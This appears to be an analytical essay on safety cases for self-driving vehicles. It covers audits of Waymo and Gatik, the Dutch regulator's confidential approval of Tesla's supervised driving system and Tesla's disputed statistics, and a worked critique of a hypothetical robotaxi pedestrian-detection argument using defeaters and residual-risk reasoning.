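Developers also commission audits, which can be narrower than they sound. In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for creating claims and identifying evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they apply those policies consistently. They also spent several days observing remote assistance, and concluded that both programmes follow industry guidance. Waymo's announcement includes no finding on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or on how often remote assistants are wrong. Two months later, an assistant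 wrongly told a car in Austin that a school bus did not have active signals. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but good training and procedures don't establish how often assistants make such mistakes.

TÜV SÜD also assessed Gatik, a self-driving freight company, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the finding concerned Gatik's approach to developing a safety case. Gatik (2025) contrasted the review with the "self-certified safety audits" that it called the industry norm. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a deeper review, in which a third party assesses the evidence for each claim. An assessor who examines the evidence for a perception system can discover that all the test encounters date from June, while an audit of the process may show only that the company has a procedure for choosing test data.

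### The dispute over Tesla's data

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" under UN Regulation 171 in April 2026. Because a person has to supervise the system, RDW was not judging a safety case for a driverless car. But anyone who wants to check an authority's judgement faces much the same obstacles with either kind of system.

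RDW has since advocated the system's adoption across the EU, but it will not explain how it evaluated the system or why it concluded that the system is safe. RDW told Kirkham and Mannes (*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, 2026) that releasing such details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024, but RDW says that it decided independently to withhold the details, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Asked The Dutch To Promise Its FSD Data Would Never Go* (2026). Regulators in six other European countries also refuse to release test data, including data they received from RDW. Frank Mutze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that the public must simply trust that RDW "have done their homework".

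Researchers who could examine some of what Tesla sent to regulators called its safety figures misleading, Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. As Carscoops explains, Tesla compared its rate of airbag-deployment crashes with an American rate that includes milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is more than 12 years old.

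A European study by Tesla compared professional drivers using Full Self-Driving with ordinary owners driving manually. The professionals had driven only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles, so Tesla compared honking, indicator use, hard braking and other behaviour instead of crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that seven researchers told Reuters the study provides no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. By the rule of three, even 500,000 miles without a death could not rule out a death rate more than 500 times the American average.

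RDW says it did not rely on Tesla's statistics and tested the system extensively on tracks and public roads. Outsiders cannot tell whether those tests were thorough, though they may well have been. The same investigation found that Tesla repeatedly tried to scale back the review and partly succeeded in setting its terms. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that Tesla also balked at a bill of €365,000. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine and does not compromise its independence.

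*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November, at Tesla's request, RDW approved a cut in how far the system may exceed speed limits, from 50% to 10%. On a 50 km/h street, this lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. A high rate of missed pedestrians is much harder to observe than speeding, which anyone in or near the car can see. Secrecy about perception tests therefore does more to prevent outside scrutiny than secrecy about speed margins would.

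EU member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

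American filings can be just as uninformative. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its Cybercab robotaxi, and that the public version of the answers contains no information. Popa reports that Tesla also blacked out the software version in its reports on two fatal crashes. Without the version, an outsider cannot tell whether a later update addressed the fault.

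### Defeaters and accepted doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them. "All the test encounters date from June" is a useful defeater because somebody can investigate it, whereas "Testing is never complete" is true of every system and gives an assessor nothing to check.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes the search for defeaters part of writing a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents this as a way to counter confirmation bias, since people who want to release a product tend to notice the evidence in its favour. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), developers can even write a counter-case, which argues against the claim.

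The method also uses side claims, which state what must be true for a step in the argument to work. The first robotaxi argument covered only late detections and driving outside the design conditions, so it needs a side claim that the car cannot injure a pedestrian in any other way. A detector that reports a pedestrian in time but in the wrong place would make that claim false.

When a defeater proves correct, the developer can change the system, gather more evidence or narrow the claim. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that any defeater left unanswered must become an explicitly accepted residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts the remaining doubts into those about reasoning, evidence and context, which closely matches Burton's division.

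The goal of Assurance 2.0 is confidence so well founded that no credible new information would overturn it. A pedestrian detector can hardly meet that standard, because someone may later discover that it fails in conditions such as freezing fog. Its safety case will have to include doubts that the developer has accepted, and the developer has to consider them together because small risks add up.

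Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at the self-driving company Wayve, list managing residual doubt as one of the method's unsolved problems. They propose a grid to make arguments more complete. The grid divides development into requirements, testing and deployment, and each stage has six headings borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes it harder to forget a whole topic, such as how staff label images, but it will not help anyone think of a specific unusual case, such as a man carrying a mattress.

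### A review of the robotaxi argument

Suppose the robotaxi company submits this argument for its retrained detector:

- Target: One serious pedestrian injury from a missed detection per 100 million miles is acceptable. Evidence: human drivers on the same streets seriously injure four.
- Known hazards: Engineers have found the situations in which the detector fails dangerously and have dealt with each one. Evidence: a list of 500 situations, to which the last three months of testing added only two.
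- Miss rate: The new detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 critical encounters. Evidence: no misses in a sealed set of 3,000 encounters.
- Safeguards: When the detector misses someone, other sensors and remote staff prevent injury 99 times in 100. Evidence: simulations of the old detector's 100 misses in 100,000 recorded encounters, one of which ended in injury.
- Update: The new detector is no worse than the old one. Evidence: it passes the regression suite and finds 60 of the 100 people the old one missed.
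- Monitoring and repair: If any of this is wrong, the company will notice and correct it promptly. Evidence: monitoring found ten critical misses last year, against an allowance of 50.

The target compares the four pedestrians that human drivers injure, from all causes combined, with a company limit that covers only missed detections. If a robotaxi detects a pedestrian but brakes too late, the injury does not count toward the limit. To answer this objection, the company would need a limit on pedestrian injuries from every cause, with a stated share for perception, and figures showing which pedestrians bear the risk. An authority should also confirm the limit, because the company benefits from a lenient one.

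Finding only two new hazards in three months is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete if engineers kept searching the same streets in the same weather. The company could ask an outside team to compile its own list without seeing the existing one. If 40 of the team's 50 situations were already on the company's list, that would suggest the company's list covers roughly 80% of hazardous situations and is missing about 125. As with the earlier estimate of unseen misses, the true number would be higher if both teams overlooked the same situations.

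A test with no misses supports the claimed miss rate only as an average across conditions. Even if the sample matched a full year of driving, about 300 of the 3,000 encounters would be at night in heavy rain. No misses in 300 encounters gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 for those conditions, where the company needs 1 in 10,000. A detector with a miss rate of 1 in 100 in those conditions and no misses elsewhere would still meet the overall limit of 1 in 1,000. But half of its misses would cause serious injury, or 50 seriously injured pedestrians per 100 million miles driven by the fleet. The company needs separate results for each dangerous condition, with staged tests where it cannot collect enough road data.

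The evidence for the safeguards is weaker than it looks. One injury in 100 simulated misses is compatible with a true injury rate of nearly 5% per miss. Showing from road data that this rate is at most 1% would take 300 critical misses without an injury. At the permitted miss rate, that would take six years of driving, the same time needed to show directly that the system meets the injury limit.

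The simulations also cover only people the old detector missed, and the new one misses 30 others. The company could stage several hundred encounters on a track with the camera network switched off, focusing on conditions where the new detector fails. It should also remove the remote staff from this claim, because a car requests help when it is uncertain, and a pedestrian it has not detected would not trigger a request.

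Those 30 people also undermine the claim about the update. The company reported the 60 repairs but left out the new misses, which are not in its regression suite. An assessor should ask for every recorded encounter in which the old detector found the pedestrian and the new one did not, and for the conditions in each.

The company's figures are inconsistent with its claim about monitoring. The old detector missed 1 in 1,000 recorded encounters, so it should have missed about 50 people in a year of 50,000 encounters. Monitoring found ten, which suggests that it detects only one miss in five. The company could check this estimate by staging misses and counting how many monitoring detects.

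Finally, nobody could show that the company had failed to correct a fault "promptly", because the word sets no deadline. A stronger commitment might be to suspend service in the relevant conditions within a day of three critical misses with the same cause, and to resume only after a new version passes a fresh test. The company should name someone outside the product team who can order the suspension. It should also report how often its past repairs worked the first time, because a first repair can fail, as when Waymo's school bus violations continued after the first update.

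### The weak points in order

This ranking is based on how far the injury rate could exceed the limit if a part of the argument fails, and how likely anyone is to find out. It is a judgement about missed pedestrians, and the order would be different for other hazards.

| Rank | Weak point | Reason for its position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring that cannot see misses | It can hide every other error, and a low count looks like good news |
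| 2 | Completeness of the known hazards | No analysis can prove that the list is complete, and one gap affects every car |
| 3 | Independence of the safeguards | A shared weakness can multiply injuries fiftyfold, and road data accumulate very slowly |
| 4 | Representativeness of the test data | The error can be just as large, but a year of sampling and staged tests would reduce it |
| 5 | Carry-over after updates | The problem returns with every release, but fresh tests and a phased rollout limit the harm |
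| 6 | Improvement plans without triggers or deadlines | Known faults stay on the road longer, but the company can fix the plan in writing |
| 7 | Criteria chosen by the developer | A lenient target undermines the whole case, but an assessor can read the target and object |
| 8 | Reliance on remote staff | They offer little protection against missed pedestrians in any case |

An assessor can see the target, but the public cannot see Waymo's targets or how RDW measured safety, so for outsiders the criteria belong near the top of the list of weaknesses. Remote staff would rank much higher for stopped school buses, where the car detects its own uncertainty. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group lists remote assistance among the topics that the first version of its rules does not address.

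### How reliable is the reviewing?

Assessors can miss bad reasoning too. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues published a study of three real safety arguments, two from European air traffic management and one for a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They found fallacies, including the omission of key evidence. The robotaxi company makes the same omission when it reports 60 repairs without the 30 new misses. The three arguments were serious documents about dangerous systems, but they are too few to show how common such errors are.

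In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review of 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious design flaws that had existed for decades. Its writers had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they left many hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, for failing to do its job properly. An outside reviewer is therefore little help if they share the developer's belief that the system is obviously safe, and a robotaxi company that has driven millions of miles with few injuries could easily encourage that belief.

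Putting a number on confidence does not solve this. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They found cases in which the methods gave implausible answers, although supporters had usually illustrated each method with an example that gave a plausible one. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. An assessor can still use these calculations to see which doubts matter most, but they are a poor basis for a rule such as "release at 95%".

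Researchers have also tried using language models to find defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such tools as promising but limited in range and reliant on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) goes further by having models review safety cases, guided by formal rules. Most of the earlier work it surveys used OpenAI's GPT-4 and related models. Those results are a poor guide to what current models could find, because current models are far more capable.

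Judging defeaters from a language model may be harder than producing them. If a model raises 300 objections to the robotaxi argument overnight, people still have to check which are true. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which two safety experts reviewed such defeaters and agreed little on their quality. The paper proposes a program that rates defeaters automatically. This could make the ratings consistent, but it cannot settle what makes a defeater good while experts disagree. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage defeaters, which becomes more useful as models produce more of them.

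### What developers reply

Developers can fairly reply that no other method deals better with unknown risks. A fixed driving test covers only situations that its designers thought of, and demonstrating safety by mileage takes years. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) noted that there was no consensus on how to measure automated driving against human driving. A safety case can at least combine several kinds of evidence and put the gaps in writing, as the engineers of the German driverless train did. This is a good reason to keep using safety cases, but not to accept a weak one. The company could collect the evidence needed to address most of the defeaters to the robotaxi argument.

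Another reply is that an assessor who demands an answer to every doubt will never approve anything. Assurance 2.0 allows for this by letting developers openly accept a doubt. Their acceptance is more convincing if they give a reason, estimate the possible harm and name the person who accepted it. Review also costs money, but little compared with the cost of a fleet. Tesla's €365,000 bill would be €365 per car if spread over just 1,000 cars.

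Full disclosure has more substantial drawbacks. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report from a 2024 seminar of engineers and researchers that companies treat their training data as a competitive advantage, which makes their models harder to evaluate. A test set also loses its value once engineers can train on it. And a company that must publish its list of accepted doubts may write a less honest list.

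These are good reasons to keep images, network weights and sealed tests private, but an assessor can examine all of them under a confidentiality agreement. They are much weaker reasons to hide the target, the number of test encounters in each condition, or the method for counting misses. RDW could publish how many staged pedestrians Tesla's system failed to detect, and in what light and weather, without revealing how the detector works.
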